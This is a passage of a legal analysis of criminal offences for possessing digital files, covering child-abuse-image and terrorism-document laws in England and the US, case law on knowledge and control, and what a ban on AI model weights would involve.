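# Criminal bans on possessing digital files: how they are enforced, and what a ban on AI model weights would require

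## What the bans cover and why possession itself is a crime

A possession offence for digital files punishes people for having a certain kind of file, rather than for selling it or doing harm with it. The best-known of these offences concern child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or videos that depict the sexual abuse of children. Legislators have extended this approach to a few other kinds of file. In the UK, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to have a document of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist. New South Wales, in Australia, bans possession of digital blueprints for making guns. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 covers AI models made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images.

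A contraband file is one that the law forbids people to possess, whatever they intend to do with it, unless a defence applies. The law treats it roughly as it treats heroin, which is illegal to possess even if the person has no plans for it.

Many illegal activities involve files that are not contraband in this sense. New Jersey prohibits publishing computer files that contain digital firearms information, according to the rule's challengers in the Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026); the offence is publishing the files. Copyright law targets unlicensed copying and dealing in the copies, and a person in Britain or the United States does not commit a crime merely by keeping a pirated film on a home computer. Section 6 of the UK's Fraud Act 2006 is closer to a contraband ban because it punishes possession, including possession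 of data, but only where the person has the item for use in fraud. If a bank investigator and a thief hold identical lists of stolen card numbers, only the thief commits an offence. With a contraband file, the prosecution does not have to prove such a purpose, though the defendant may, in some cases, raise purpose as a defence.

### The main image offences

The four provisions below are the main ones in England and Wales and in US federal law. Scotland, Northern Ireland and the US states have their own counterparts. The US prison terms are for people with no relevant earlier conviction.

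| Provision | Conduct | Material | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of Children Act 1978, s. 1 | Taking, making, distributing or showing; possessing with a view to distributing or showing | Indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child | 10 years |
| Criminal Justice Act 1988, s. 160 | Possessing | Indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child | 5 years |
| 18 U.S.C. § 2252 | Transporting, receiving, distributing; possessing, or accessing with intent to view | Visual depiction made by using a real minor in sexually explicit conduct | 20 years, with a minimum of 5, for receipt or distribution; 10 years for possession, or 20 if the child was prepubescent or under 12 |
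| 18 U.S.C. § 2252A | Largely the same conduct | "Child pornography", a definition that also takes in some altered and computer-generated images | The same terms for the same conduct |

In all four, a child is anyone under 18, but the two systems describe the forbidden material differently. Parliament left "indecent" undefined, so a jury applies what it takes to be recognised standards of propriety. Congress instead listed the acts that count as "sexually explicit conduct", and the core of its definition concerns how the image was made. *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Selig, 2026) explains that a depiction counts if its production involved the use of a minor engaging in such conduct. Selig wrote it for a client whose case concerned receipt.

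American federal prosecutors must also show a link with interstate commerce, because Congress has no general power to punish crime. In *United States of America v. Daniel Kroeker* (2025), the Tenth Circuit held that when an indictment charges someone with receiving material "in interstate commerce", the government must prove that the material travelled between states, and that showing it came from the internet is not enough.

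Downloading an illegal file can often be charged either as possession or as a more serious offence with a heavier penalty. English courts have held since *R v Bowden*, in 1999, that a person who deliberately downloads an indecent photograph "makes" one, an offence under the 1978 statute with a ten-year maximum. In the United States, almost anyone who possesses a downloaded file has also received it, so the prosecutor's choice of charge decides whether the five-year minimum for receipt applies.

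### Three arguments for punishing possession

Penalties on this scale need a justification, since keeping a file does not hurt anyone in an obvious way. American courts have had to spell one out because the Supreme Court ruled in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that the state cannot punish some private possession. Judge Lee (2026) recounts in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* that officers found three reels of obscene film in a man's home, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech does not cover obscenity, a narrow legal category of sexual material that is patently offensive by community standards and lacks serious value. The Court still reversed the conviction. Georgia had argued that it was protecting the man's mind from the effects of what he watched, and the Court did not accept that as a legitimate concern of the state.

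So a state that wants to punish possession at home needs a reason other than protecting the possessor's morals. For CSAM, legislators and courts have relied on three such reasons.

The market argument starts from the fact that producing these images requires abusing a child. Producers do it partly because other people want the images, and everyone who acquires one adds to that demand. Therefore, if the law deters people from acquiring the images, adults will abuse fewer children to make them. The Supreme Court accepted the first part of this argument in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), which concerned a man who sold two films to an undercover officer. It reasoned that advertising and selling the material give people an economic motive to produce it. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this reasoning to possession at home. Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in Osborne's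 house, and he relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* in his defense. The Court answered that Ohio, unlike Georgia, was trying to destroy a market that exploits children, and could attack that market at every level of the distribution chain.

The Court required only that Ohio could reasonably believe a possession ban would reduce production; the state did not have to show that it had. The weak step in the argument is from acquiring a file to creating demand. It fits a paying customer well, as it does a member of a group that trades access for new images. It fits much less well someone who copies a twenty-year-old file from a stranger, pays nothing, and leaves no trace a producer could notice. A defender of the argument can plausibly reply that even an unpaying audience encourages some producers, but the effect of one more unnoticed downloader must be very small.

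The argument from repeated harm is that an image of abuse is a permanent record of it, and its circulation injures the person depicted again, through humiliation and the fear of recognition. Each possessor takes part in that circulation and so contributes to the injury, whatever the effect on producers. *Ferber* relied on this argument to uphold a ban on distribution, and *Osborne* to uphold a ban on possession. The victim will never hear of most possessors, but they still seem to wrong the victim, since people generally accept that a man who spies on a stranger through a bathroom window wrongs her even if she never finds out. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a possessor owes the victim restitution in proportion to his part in the overall harm, and Congress later set a minimum of $3,000.

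This is the strongest of the three arguments because it covers files made long ago and people who download files without sharing them. However, it applies only to images that show a real person.

The remaining argument, that possession precedes worse crimes, combines two claims. The first is that abusers show these images to children to persuade them that sexual activity is normal. *Osborne* cited evidence of this, and there is little doubt that it happens, though a law against showing the images to a child would address it more directly. The second is that looking at the images makes a person more likely to abuse a child. The evidence for this is poor, and Lee, who surveyed some of it in a footnote, called the results inconclusive. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2021 that 43.9 percent of possession offenders had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or alongside the offence.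 That figure cannot show that viewing caused the conduct, because it covers only people who were caught and convicted, and it includes conduct that came before the offence. In its 2012 report, the Commission interpreted most research as suggesting that viewing, without other risk factors, does not cause people to commit sex offences.

A high overlap between possessors and abusers may still help the police find abusers by looking for possessors. That is a good reason to investigate possession, but a weaker reason to punish a possessor who has abused nobody.

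In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, including computer-generated images. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The argument from repeated harm did not apply to images made without a real child, because they record no crime and have no victim. The Court found only a remote connection between virtual images and any abuse they might encourage. It also rejected the grooming argument, holding that the government may not ban speech fit for adults on the grounds that children might get hold of it.

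The government had adapted the market argument, claiming that virtual images help sustain the trade in real ones. The Court found this implausible. It reasoned that if the two kinds were interchangeable, few pornographers would risk prison by abusing real children when they could make the images on a computer. That reasoning holds if virtual images replace real ones for the people who want them. But the trade could survive or grow if some of those people insist on real abuse, or if viewing virtual images leads people to seek real ones later. The Court had no data on which of these happens.

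Finally, the government argued that it could not prosecute people for real images if it could not tell them from virtual ones, a difficulty that was largely hypothetical in 2002. The Court replied that the state may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

### Images with no real child

Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower statute. Section 1466A of the federal criminal code covers obscene depictions of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, and it expressly does not require that the minor exist. Because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, this statute seemed easier to defend in court. But *Stanley* had protected the possession of obscenity at home, and for two decades it was unclear whether that protection would bar a prosecution under Section 1466A for possession at home.

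They met in the case of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer. According to the government, he used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions, to create realistic sexual images of young children, and sent some of them to a minor on Instagram. A search of his home turned up devices with more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them sexual images of children, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Anderegg*, a summary for law students. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors and with transferring obscene matter to a minor. They conceded that the images in the charges did not depict any real child.

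Anderegg asked the trial court to dismiss the production and possession counts, arguing that he had a right to make and keep obscene material in his own home. In 2025 Chief Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession count under *Stanley* but let the other three counts stand, including production. The government appealed, and on August 25, 2026 a unanimous panel of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, upheld the dismissal.

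In the judgment, which Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reprints with a concurrence, the panel rejected two government arguments against applying *Stanley* before it reached the main issue. The government first argued that the case involved commerce and not just the home, because Anderegg's laptop had crossed state lines and he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The panel thought that the reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and added that the later decisions narrowing *Stanley* all concerned importing, transporting or distributing obscene material. The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material about adults. The panel disagreed because the decision in *Stanley* had depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

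The remaining issue was whether a compelling interest could override the right, as it had in *Osborne*. The government cited four concerns: grooming, the normalising of abuse, the market for real images, and the growing difficulty of telling real images from synthetic ones. Lee held that the Supreme Court had rejected all four in *Free Speech Coalition*. The government could still have tried to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse under that decision, but in Lee's view it had merely restated its old arguments. The panel admitted to misgivings, but a change in technology does not allow a lower court to overrule the Supreme Court.

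The ruling covers only possession at home of images that depict nobody real, and the defendant still faces trial on three other counts. Production remains punishable. In June 2026 a federal jury in Springfield took about 50 minutes to convict a man named Koppenhaver. According to the Justice Department (2026), he had used an AI website to depict female celebrities as minors suffering sexual abuse, and he also had images of real children.

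Elsewhere the law is less settled. The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025) upheld a conviction over anime images on the ground that obscenity is unprotected whether or not the child is real. That decision does not squarely conflict with the Seventh Circuit's, because Seaton was convicted under a different part of § 1466A, which his lawyers' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) describes as covering possession with intent to distribute. Wisconsin now has its own statute on virtual images, and *Illinois man charged under Wisconsin AI child porn law* (Ramirez, 2026) reports a possession prosecution in which the defence has raised constitutional objections. A state court hearing such a case does not have to follow the Seventh Circuit.

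Two of the three judges in *Anderegg* asked the Supreme Court for guidance, and Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants it to clarify the law. The most likely basis for a different answer is a concurrence that Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2002. He suggested that if technology ever made it impossible to prove that an image showed a real child, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of lawful images. Von Spakovsky and Peluso (2026), in *Clarence Thomas offers a path to ban realistic AI child abuse images*, see this as a constitutional way forward. The argument would need evidence of failed prosecutions. Thomas noted in 2002 that the government could not point to any defendant who had been acquitted by claiming that his images were computer-generated. Synthetic images are now good enough to make that defence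 believable, but this doesn't show that prosecutions have failed because of it, and the judges in *Anderegg* thought the record before them insufficient.

Lee also suggested in his concurrence that demand for synthetic images might create demand for real ones as training material, since researchers have found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators. That finding is real, but the rest of the argument is guesswork so far. Someone would have to show that people who keep synthetic images cause developers to seek out new abuse images, and that abusers produce more of them as a result.

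In Britain, Anderegg's images, as the government describes them, would fall under section 160, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. Prosecutors would not need to establish whether a real child was involved, because the law also covers pseudo-photographs, which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. If the main impression is that the person shown is a child, the law treats the image as showing one. Drawings and cartoons fall under a separate offence in section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which punishes possession of a "prohibited image" of a child with up to three years in prison. The image must be pornographic, must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and must either focus on the child's genitals or anal region or portray one of a list of sexual acts.

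Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, attributes the contrast to a constitutional setting with no real British counterpart, which seems right. British courts can declare a statute incompatible with the right to free expression, but they cannot strike it down, and the right allows restrictions that are necessary to prevent crime or protect morals. The British approach spares the police the problem that worried Thomas. It also means that a person can go to prison over an image that shows no real person, which is justified only by the weakest of the three arguments and by making prosecution easier.

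### Model weights and the enforcement chain

Besides the images, Anderegg's laptop held Stable Diffusion, an AI model stored as one or a few files. These files contain the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights, as Anderegg did. The government alleges that he then added components that let it depict human genitalia. The Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment* (2024) charged him under two statutes on obscene material, neither of which concerns possession of the model.

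The arguments for banning possession of images do not transfer easily to model weights. A model is not a photograph of anyone, so the argument from repeated harm barely applies, except perhaps where the training data included abuse images. The market argument is weak for the same reason. The remaining argument is that possession comes before something worse. That claim is at least concrete for a model, because a model is a tool and people can specify what it would make.

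To enforce a ban on possessing any kind of file, the authorities must recognise the file as forbidden, find out who has it, open the device that holds it, and prove that the person knew about it. All four steps were unusually easy in Anderegg's case. In October 2023 Instagram's parent company, Meta, spotted suspected CSAM in a direct message and reported it to the CyberTipline, the system through which the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives such reports. Investigators linked the account to Anderegg, obtained a warrant, and searched his home, laptop and phones. The message history showed the account's user explaining to the minor how he had made the pictures. Few suspects leave such clear evidence of what they knew, and a file can end up on a computer without its owner having asked for it.

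## When a person possesses a file and knows it

In criminal law, possessing something means having custody or control of it and knowing that one has it. Judges worked out this definition mainly in cases about drugs and weapons, where it is rarely hard to apply. If police find a packet of heroin in a person's coat, usually the only dispute is whether he knew it was there.

Both parts of the definition are hard to apply to files. A web browser keeps a cache, which stores copies of the pictures on pages a person visits so that the pages load faster next time, and many users don't know it exists. Deleting a file normally removes only the computer's record of its location, and the data stays on the disk until something else overwrites it. A photograph in a cloud account sits on a company's server, possibly abroad, but the account holder can open it in seconds.

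English courts have had to fit these facts into the offence of possession under section 160 and the more serious offence of "making" an indecent photograph.

### Downloading and viewing in England

Jonathan Bowden took his hard drive to a repair firm, which found indecent material on it. According to O'Hanlon (1999), in *Friday Law Report*, Bowden admitted downloading pictures of young boys for his own use and printing some of them, but said he had not known this was illegal. His barrister argued that "make" meant "create" and did not cover mere downloading. The Court of Appeal applied the dictionary meaning, "to cause to exist", and accepted the prosecution's point that a download creates new material within the country. The reasoning is literally correct, but it makes copying a picture the same offence as producing one by abusing a child, so the judge has to distinguish between them at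 sentencing.

In the next case, *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions; Goodland v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), the defendant had saved some images in a directory, and his browser had stored others in its cache. A magistrate convicted him of possessing the cached images, reasoning that his knowledge was irrelevant, and dismissed the charges of making images. The Divisional Court disagreed on both points. It held that only intentional copying counts as making, so he had made the images in the directory but not those in the cache. He also did not possess the cached images, because he did not know about the cache. The court compared him to someone with a gun in his bag. If he knows about the bag, he is guilty even if he does not know about the gun, but if he does not know about the bag, he has committed no crime.

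The Court of Appeal's *Regina v Graham Westgarth Smith, Mike Jayson* (2002) concerned people who had viewed images without deliberately saving them. Smith had opened email attachments showing a naked girl. The court accepted that a person who opens an attachment with no idea what it is likely to contain neither makes nor possesses the image. But Smith had some idea what to expect, since the sender was thanking him for a picture of the same girl that Smith had posted online. Smith also wrote back asking for more.

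Jayson had browsed websites and clicked on small previews to bring up the full pictures. He argued that he had never intended to store or retrieve them. The court held that calling up an image on a screen counts as making a photograph, however long the image stays there. The prosecution must prove that the person acted deliberately, knowing that the image was, or was likely to be, an indecent photograph of a child.

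As a result, a person in England who looks at one of these images online faces twice the maximum sentence of someone charged only with possessing a saved collection. Prosecutors have adapted to this difference. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, describes charges under section 160 as increasingly rare and recommends keeping them for unambiguous cases, such as printed pictures.

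### Deleted files and unopened messages

In *R v Porter* (2006), the Court of Appeal considered files the defendant had deleted. *Deleted data may not amount to possession*, a thread on a forum for computer-forensics specialists, reproduces the judgment. Police had recovered 3,575 still images and 40 videos from the computers of Ross Porter, who worked in information technology. He had put 875 of the stills and seven of the videos in the recycle bin and emptied it. The other 2,700 stills survived only as traces in a photo-viewing program, and recovering them required equipment from the US government that was unavailable to the public. The trial judge told the jury that Porter possessed whatever was on his disk, deleted or not.

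The Court of Appeal quashed both of Porter's convictions for possession. It held that a person who cannot retrieve an image no longer has control of it, just as if he had destroyed a printed photograph. Porter's 15 convictions for making images, which he had not appealed, still stood.

Under this rule, whether someone controls a file depends partly on their skills and software. A technician who owns recovery software may possess the deleted files on a disk, while a neighbour with an identical disk would not. The court accepted this and left the question to juries, adding that their answers might change as computer skills spread. The rule makes sense because someone who cannot get at a picture cannot look at it or pass it on, but it gives defendants a reason to play down what they know about computers. Law Gazette's *Computers* reports a later case in which the court applied *Porter* and found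 convictions over deleted files unsafe because the defendant did not appear to have the software to open them.

In 2018 the court considered the case of Cyprian Okoro, who had an indecent video of a young boy in a password-protected storage app on his phone. He claimed that someone had sent it to him on WhatsApp, that he had never watched it, and that it had gone into the app by mistake. His barrister argued that a person cannot possess something without knowing it is there.

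In *Cyprian Okoro (No 3) v R* (2018), the Court of Appeal set out the test that English courts now use. The defendant must have been capable of accessing the image, and must have known that he possessed "an image or a group of images". The prosecution does not have to prove that he knew what they showed. The court relied on an earlier case about a man with a bag of DVDs, in which the prosecution had to prove that he knew he had the discs, but did not have to prove that he knew what was on them. Okoro accepted that he had received images and that they were on his phone, so he had in effect admitted possession.

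The court reasoned that if prosecutors had to prove knowledge of the contents, the defences Parliament wrote for people who had not seen an image would be pointless. That is a sound reading of the statute, but "a group of images" is a loose standard for a device that holds thousands of them. Nearly everyone knows that their phone stores pictures from chats, and a researcher who downloads millions of images to train an AI model knows that he has them. The court also held that nobody can be convicted over material he was "genuinely totally unaware" of. It is unclear how much this helps someone who knows about a folder but does not know that a particular file is in it.

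### Cached images in the United States

The federal statutes punish "knowing" possession without defining possession, so American judges have also turned to dictionaries and drug cases. Much of their analysis has concerned files in a browser's cache.

In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Tucker* (2002), a man on parole in Utah argued that his browser had saved the images against his will, since he deleted them after each session. The court rejected this argument because Tucker conceded that he knew the browser stored what he viewed, and he kept viewing images anyway. He could also copy, print or email the cached files like any others. The court did not decide whether someone who didn't know about the cache would be guilty, or whether viewing an image would be enough if the computer saved no copy.

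The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Romm* (2006) put more weight on what the defendant did with the images on his screen. Stuart Romm had searched for them from a hotel room in Las Vegas, kept the ones he liked on screen for about five minutes, and then deleted them. He argued that he had only looked. The court held that he controlled the images while they were on screen, because he could enlarge, print or email them. It added that a defendant must at least know that the images are stored on something he possesses, and Romm did not dispute that he knew.

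John Kuchinski admitted downloading 110 images, and at least 15,000 more were in his cache. In *United States v. Kuchinski* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that the sentencing judge should not have counted the cached images, because there was no evidence that Kuchinski knew the cache existed. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, 110 images added two levels to the seriousness of the offence, while more than 600 added five. The court upheld his conviction but sent the case back for a new sentence.

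The court's exception for cases with some other sign of control over the images turned out to be broad. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit held that a man named Zarn had controlled his cached images whether or not he knew about the cache, because he had searched for them, displayed them and moved from one to another. That comes close to treating viewing as possession. Other courts were divided. In *United States v. Dobbs* (2011) the Tenth Circuit reversed the conviction of a man with over 150 images in his cache, because the government had not shown that he ever saw the ones at issue. In *United States v. Winkler* (2011) the Fifth Circuit upheld a conviction for receipt based on images in temporary storage.

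In *People v. Kent*, New York's highest court considered the case of a college professor who had more than a hundred child pornography images in the cache of his work computer. Bloomberg Law's *Searching for, Viewing Images on Web Site Doesn’t Qualify as Possession* (2012) reports that the court held that viewing alone is not possession, and that the prosecution must show an affirmative act such as printing, saving or downloading. The court dismissed only two of the dozens of counts against Kent, according to eSchool News' *Court dismisses two counts, upholds others in professor’s child porn viewing case* (2012). The day after the ruling, a state senator announced a bill to cover people who knowingly access the material with intent to view it (Golden, *Senator Golden*, 2012), and the legislature adopted that wording later in the year.

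Congress had made the same change to federal law in 2008. A federal prosecutor can now convict someone for deliberately accessing an illegal image to view it, without proving that he controlled a stored copy. This seems better than stretching the meaning of possession, because the offence describes what the person did wrong. *Reforming the law on child sexual abuse images* (Horsman, 2016) proposed an "accessing" offence for England too. That term would describe what Jayson did more accurately than "making" does.

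### Who has to prove what

In a possession case, American prosecutors have to prove more about what the defendant knew than English prosecutors do. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the US Supreme Court read the federal statute as requiring proof that the defendant knew the material showed minors in sexually explicit conduct. In England, a defendant who possessed an image without knowing what it showed has to prove that he didn't know.

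| Offence | What the prosecution must prove about knowledge | What the defendant may prove in defence |
|---|---|---|
| Making (England) | He acted deliberately, knowing the image was, or was likely to be, an indecent photograph of a child | Nothing specific to unseen or unsolicited images |
| Possession (England) | He knew he had the image, or a group of images that included it | He had a legitimate reason; or he had not seen it and neither knew nor had cause to suspect that it was indecent; or it came unrequested and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time |
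| Possession (US federal) | He knew he had the material and knew what it showed | He had fewer than three images, and promptly and in good faith took reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them |

The English defendant has to show that his account is more likely true than not, so a jury that considers it exactly as likely as the prosecution's must convict him.

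The conviction of Robyn Williams is a good test of whether this is fair. In February 2018 Williams, then a temporary chief superintendent in London's Metropolitan Police, received a WhatsApp video of a man abusing a girl of about five. Her sister, Jennifer Hodge, had received it from her own partner and forwarded it to Williams and 16 other people, with a message saying how sad it was and that she hoped the man would be jailed for life. The prosecution did not suggest that Williams had any sexual interest in the video, and there was no evidence that she ever played it.

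Williams opened the chat 44 minutes after the message arrived, according to the Court of Appeal's *William & Ors v R* (2021), and for 12 seconds her phone displayed a clear still from the video, with the abuse visible. Within a minute she rang her sister, who did not answer, and then sent a message asking her to call. Two days later, after another recipient had reported the video, the police questioned Williams. She told the jury that she might have seen the still but had not registered what it was. They convicted her of possession and acquitted her of improperly exercising her police powers, and the judge ordered 200 hours of unpaid work. The Court of Appeal refused her permission to appeal, calling the case against her strong.

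Nobody disputed that Williams knew she had received an image and could open it. That was enough to establish possession, and it was then up to her to prove any defence. If prosecutors had charged her with making the image, a more serious offence, they would have had to prove that she knew what it was likely to show. It is hard to see why a defendant should have less protection against the lesser charge.

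In most crimes, only the defendant knows what she intended, and prosecutors prove it from circumstances, as they tried to do here with the phone calls. This weakens the usual justification for reversing the burden, which is that only the defendant knows what she noticed. The evidence against Williams may well have been enough to convict her under the ordinary rule. If so, prosecutors need the reverse burden less than its defenders suppose.

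According to the Crown Prosecution Service, a conviction for possession also automatically puts a person on the sex offenders' register and bars them from working with children, although they can make representations against the bar. At worst, Williams failed for two days to delete or report a video she never wanted. She did not pass it on, so she added very little to the harm its circulation did to the child. Her particular duty as a police officer to report such a video seems a better reason to discipline her professionally than to treat her as a sex offender.

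### An unsolicited image in a group chat

Suppose a woman in London belongs to a large group chat, and another member posts an abuse image. Her phone saves it automatically and copies it to her cloud account. That evening she opens the chat, sees the image, and deletes the message.

The recipient does not possess the image until she knows that pictures have arrived. Under *Okoro*, she probably possesses it once she sees a notification that someone has posted photos, though she could defend herself by proving that she had not looked at them and had no cause for suspicion. Opening the chat does not count as making the image, because she does not know what the chat is likely to contain. The Crown Prosecution Service lists receiving an image on social media, "even if unsolicited", among the things that can count as making. That is hard to reconcile with the decision in *Smith and Jayson* unless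 the recipient knew what was coming.

Now that she has seen the picture, she can no longer claim ignorance. She has to rely on the defence for unsolicited images, which requires that she not keep the picture for an unreasonable time. If she opens it again to check who posted it, she arguably "makes" a photograph in the legal sense, and that defence does not cover making.

Deleting the message may not delete the picture. An expert in Okoro's case explained that when a user deletes a WhatsApp message containing a video, the video stays in the phone's gallery. She could still open such a file, so the dispute would be about what she knew. The judges in *Porter* suggested, without deciding the point, that the prosecution would have to prove she did not believe the image was beyond her control. On that view, she is innocent if she thinks the picture is gone. A prosecutor might answer, relying on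 the looser wording in *Okoro*, that she knew her phone kept a collection of pictures from the chat.

It probably makes no difference that the cloud copy is on somebody else's machine. *Porter* described control as the ability to bring an image up on screen, print it or send it to someone, and she can do all of that by logging in. If she knows that her phone backs up her pictures, the cloud copy is much like one in the gallery. If she has never noticed the backup, it resembles the cache in *Atkins*, and she does not possess it.

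In Chicago, under federal law, the same woman would be safer at first, because she did not knowingly receive the image or open the chat intending to view it. If she keeps it after seeing it, she knowingly possesses it, but she has a defence if she promptly deletes or reports it. The defence requires only reasonable steps to destroy the image, so a backup she knew nothing about should not defeat it.

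The defence's weakness is its limit on the number of pictures. If the other member had posted five, she would have no defence even if she deleted them all within a minute. She would have to hope that prosecutors did not charge her, or that a jury did not regard a minute's control as knowing possession. She would also lose the defence if she showed a picture to a friend to ask what to do. The English defence has no such limit and suits group chats better, but forwarding a picture can still lead to a conviction there. A jury convicted Hodge of distributing the video even though she said she wanted it reported.

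### Proving what someone knew

Investigators usually have to infer knowledge from records on the device. Search terms are among the most useful because they show what a person was looking for before any image appeared. The Ninth Circuit relied on them against Zarn. Tucker's browser history showed repeated visits to the same sites, which led the examiner to conclude that Tucker had not come across the images by accident. The government also had an email in which Tucker asked a website's operator for access to pictures of naked girls.

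A file's location can show that somebody put it there. A clearly labelled folder is hard to explain away. The storage app on Okoro's phone was similar evidence against him, because a user had to select a file and then press a separate button to import it, and 110 of the 120 videos in the app were pornographic.

Records of use can show that the person handled the image itself. Examiners found that Romm had enlarged several small previews, and that he had erased his browsing history on the afternoon that Canadian officials put him on a flight back to the United States. In *R v Matloob Saliheen* (2026), the phone showed that the defendant had received three indecent files on WhatsApp and forwarded them to his contacts. He first told the police that he had never seen or sent them and suggested that his wife was responsible, but further enquiries ruled that out. He later argued that nobody had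 proved he viewed them. In February 2026 the Court of Appeal refused him permission to appeal against his convictions for distribution.

These records have gaps. The software in Romm's case could not show when he had deleted the images or how his browser was set up, so a detective gave an opinion based on experience. Nobody could establish whether Okoro had watched the video before his arrest. Even a log of what was on a screen does not show what the person noticed, and the judge at Williams's trial warned the jury that what is visible "is not necessarily what a person actually saw".

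## Documents useful to terrorists: the UK section 58 offence

Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to have documents such as instructions for making explosives, whether or not the person has anything to do with terrorism. Chemists, soldiers, historians and journalists may need to read such instructions, and many other people are curious about them. By contrast, hardly anyone outside the police and a few companies and charities has a good reason to keep an abuse image. Section 58 is probably the closest existing parallel to a ban on possessing AI models, which also have both lawful and unlawful uses.

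### What the prosecution must prove

Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, to possess a document containing such information, or to view such a document online. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison, three times the maximum for possessing an indecent photograph of a child.

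Unlike section 58, section 57 of the same Act depends on the person's purpose. It applies to any article, from a computer file to a bag of fertiliser, if the circumstances give rise to a reasonable suspicion that the person has it for a purpose connected with terrorism. In *R v Zafar* (2008) the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five young men who had collected extremist material, because the jury did not have to decide whether they intended to use it for an act of terrorism.

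In 2019 Parliament widened section 58 to cover viewing and raised the ten-year maximum sentence. The Home Office's *Post-legislative scrutiny of the Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019* (2025) explains that the old law covered downloading, but not streaming a video without keeping a copy. English judges had closed the same gap for indecent photographs by interpreting the word "making" broadly. Parliament's solution is clearer, but it is also broad, since a single viewing is enough after ministers dropped an earlier plan to require three.

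In *K v Regina* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that the offence covers a document only if it is likely to give a terrorist practical assistance. This excludes a train timetable, which the offence would cover if read literally, since a terrorist might find one useful. It also excludes a text that only encourages terrorism, although spreading such a text may be a separate offence. The document must also call for an explanation on its face, so prosecutors cannot use other evidence to show that the owner of an innocent-looking map planned to attack somewhere on it. They would have to charge that under section 57.

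Two years later, in *R v AY*, the court added that the document must be of practical use to a terrorist "rather than of general use to any person". This test clearly excludes a street map and covers a bomb manual. It is harder to apply to an explosives handbook that an army wrote for its soldiers and that collectors now trade. A general-purpose AI model would presumably count as of general use, even if it could help a terrorist a good deal. The offence might cover a model that someone had trained further on attack manuals, if a court accepted that a file of numbers "contains" the information.

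In *R v G; R v J* (2009), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the prosecution must also prove that the defendant had control of the record, knew he had it, and knew what kind of information was in it. He need not have known every detail. Prosecutors have to prove less than this in a case about an indecent photograph. Under the section 58 rule, they would have had to prove that Robyn Williams knew what kind of video her sister had sent.

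It is also easier for defendants to raise a defence. Section 58 requires them to "prove" a reasonable excuse, but under section 118 of the Act they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove the excuse beyond reasonable doubt. English law therefore gives more protection to someone with a bomb-making manual than to someone who received an abuse video they never asked for. The best explanation is that far more people have honest reasons for having the manual, although this doesn't help an honest person who is sent the video.

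### What counts as a reasonable excuse

In *K* the Court of Appeal had also held that even seriously criminal conduct could be a reasonable excuse, as long as the purpose was not to assist terrorism, according to a later judgment on The National Archives website. On that view, a safe-breaker with a guide to explosives had a defence, and prosecutors would in effect have to prove a terrorist purpose after all. The ruling soon allowed a defendant known as J, who had pleaded guilty to four counts under section 58, to withdraw his pleas, according to 5KBW, a set of barristers' chambers.

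The House of Lords heard his case together with that of G, a mentally ill prisoner who had collected information about explosives. G said he had done it to annoy the prison officers. The judges held that an excuse must be objectively reasonable, and that neither G's motive nor his illness qualified. They also held that *K* was based on a misreading of the Act. According to *R v G : R v J (2009)*, a summary by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, they reasoned that the defences in sections 57 and 58 use completely different language, so a court cannot treat them as meaning much the same thing.

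This was hard on G, who may have been no danger to anyone outside the prison. But if the test depended only on the defendant's motives, almost anyone who was not a terrorist would have an excuse, and section 58 would add little to section 57.

The courts still leave most excuses to juries. LCCSA's *R v AY (2010)* reports that a person may have a reasonable excuse if he intended the material for the lawful defence of others, and that a judge must let the jury consider an excuse unless no jury could find it reasonable. This makes the law flexible, but a person with an unusual reason for having a document cannot know beforehand whether having it is lawful.

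The 2019 amendments gave some people more certainty by adding a non-exhaustive list of reasonable excuses. A person has a reasonable excuse if they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the document contained information of the forbidden kind, or if they had it for work as a journalist or for academic research.

The first example seems unnecessary if the prosecution already has to prove that the defendant knew what kind of information he had, because he would never need to plead ignorance. A prosecutor could argue that knowledge must therefore be a matter for the defence, or the excuse would be pointless. The Court of Appeal accepted an argument much like this about indecent photographs in *Okoro*.

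The protection for journalism and research is more useful. It depends on what the person was doing rather than their job title, so it does not obviously exclude a student or a freelance reporter. But the police can still arrest them.

### Two manuals and a student game

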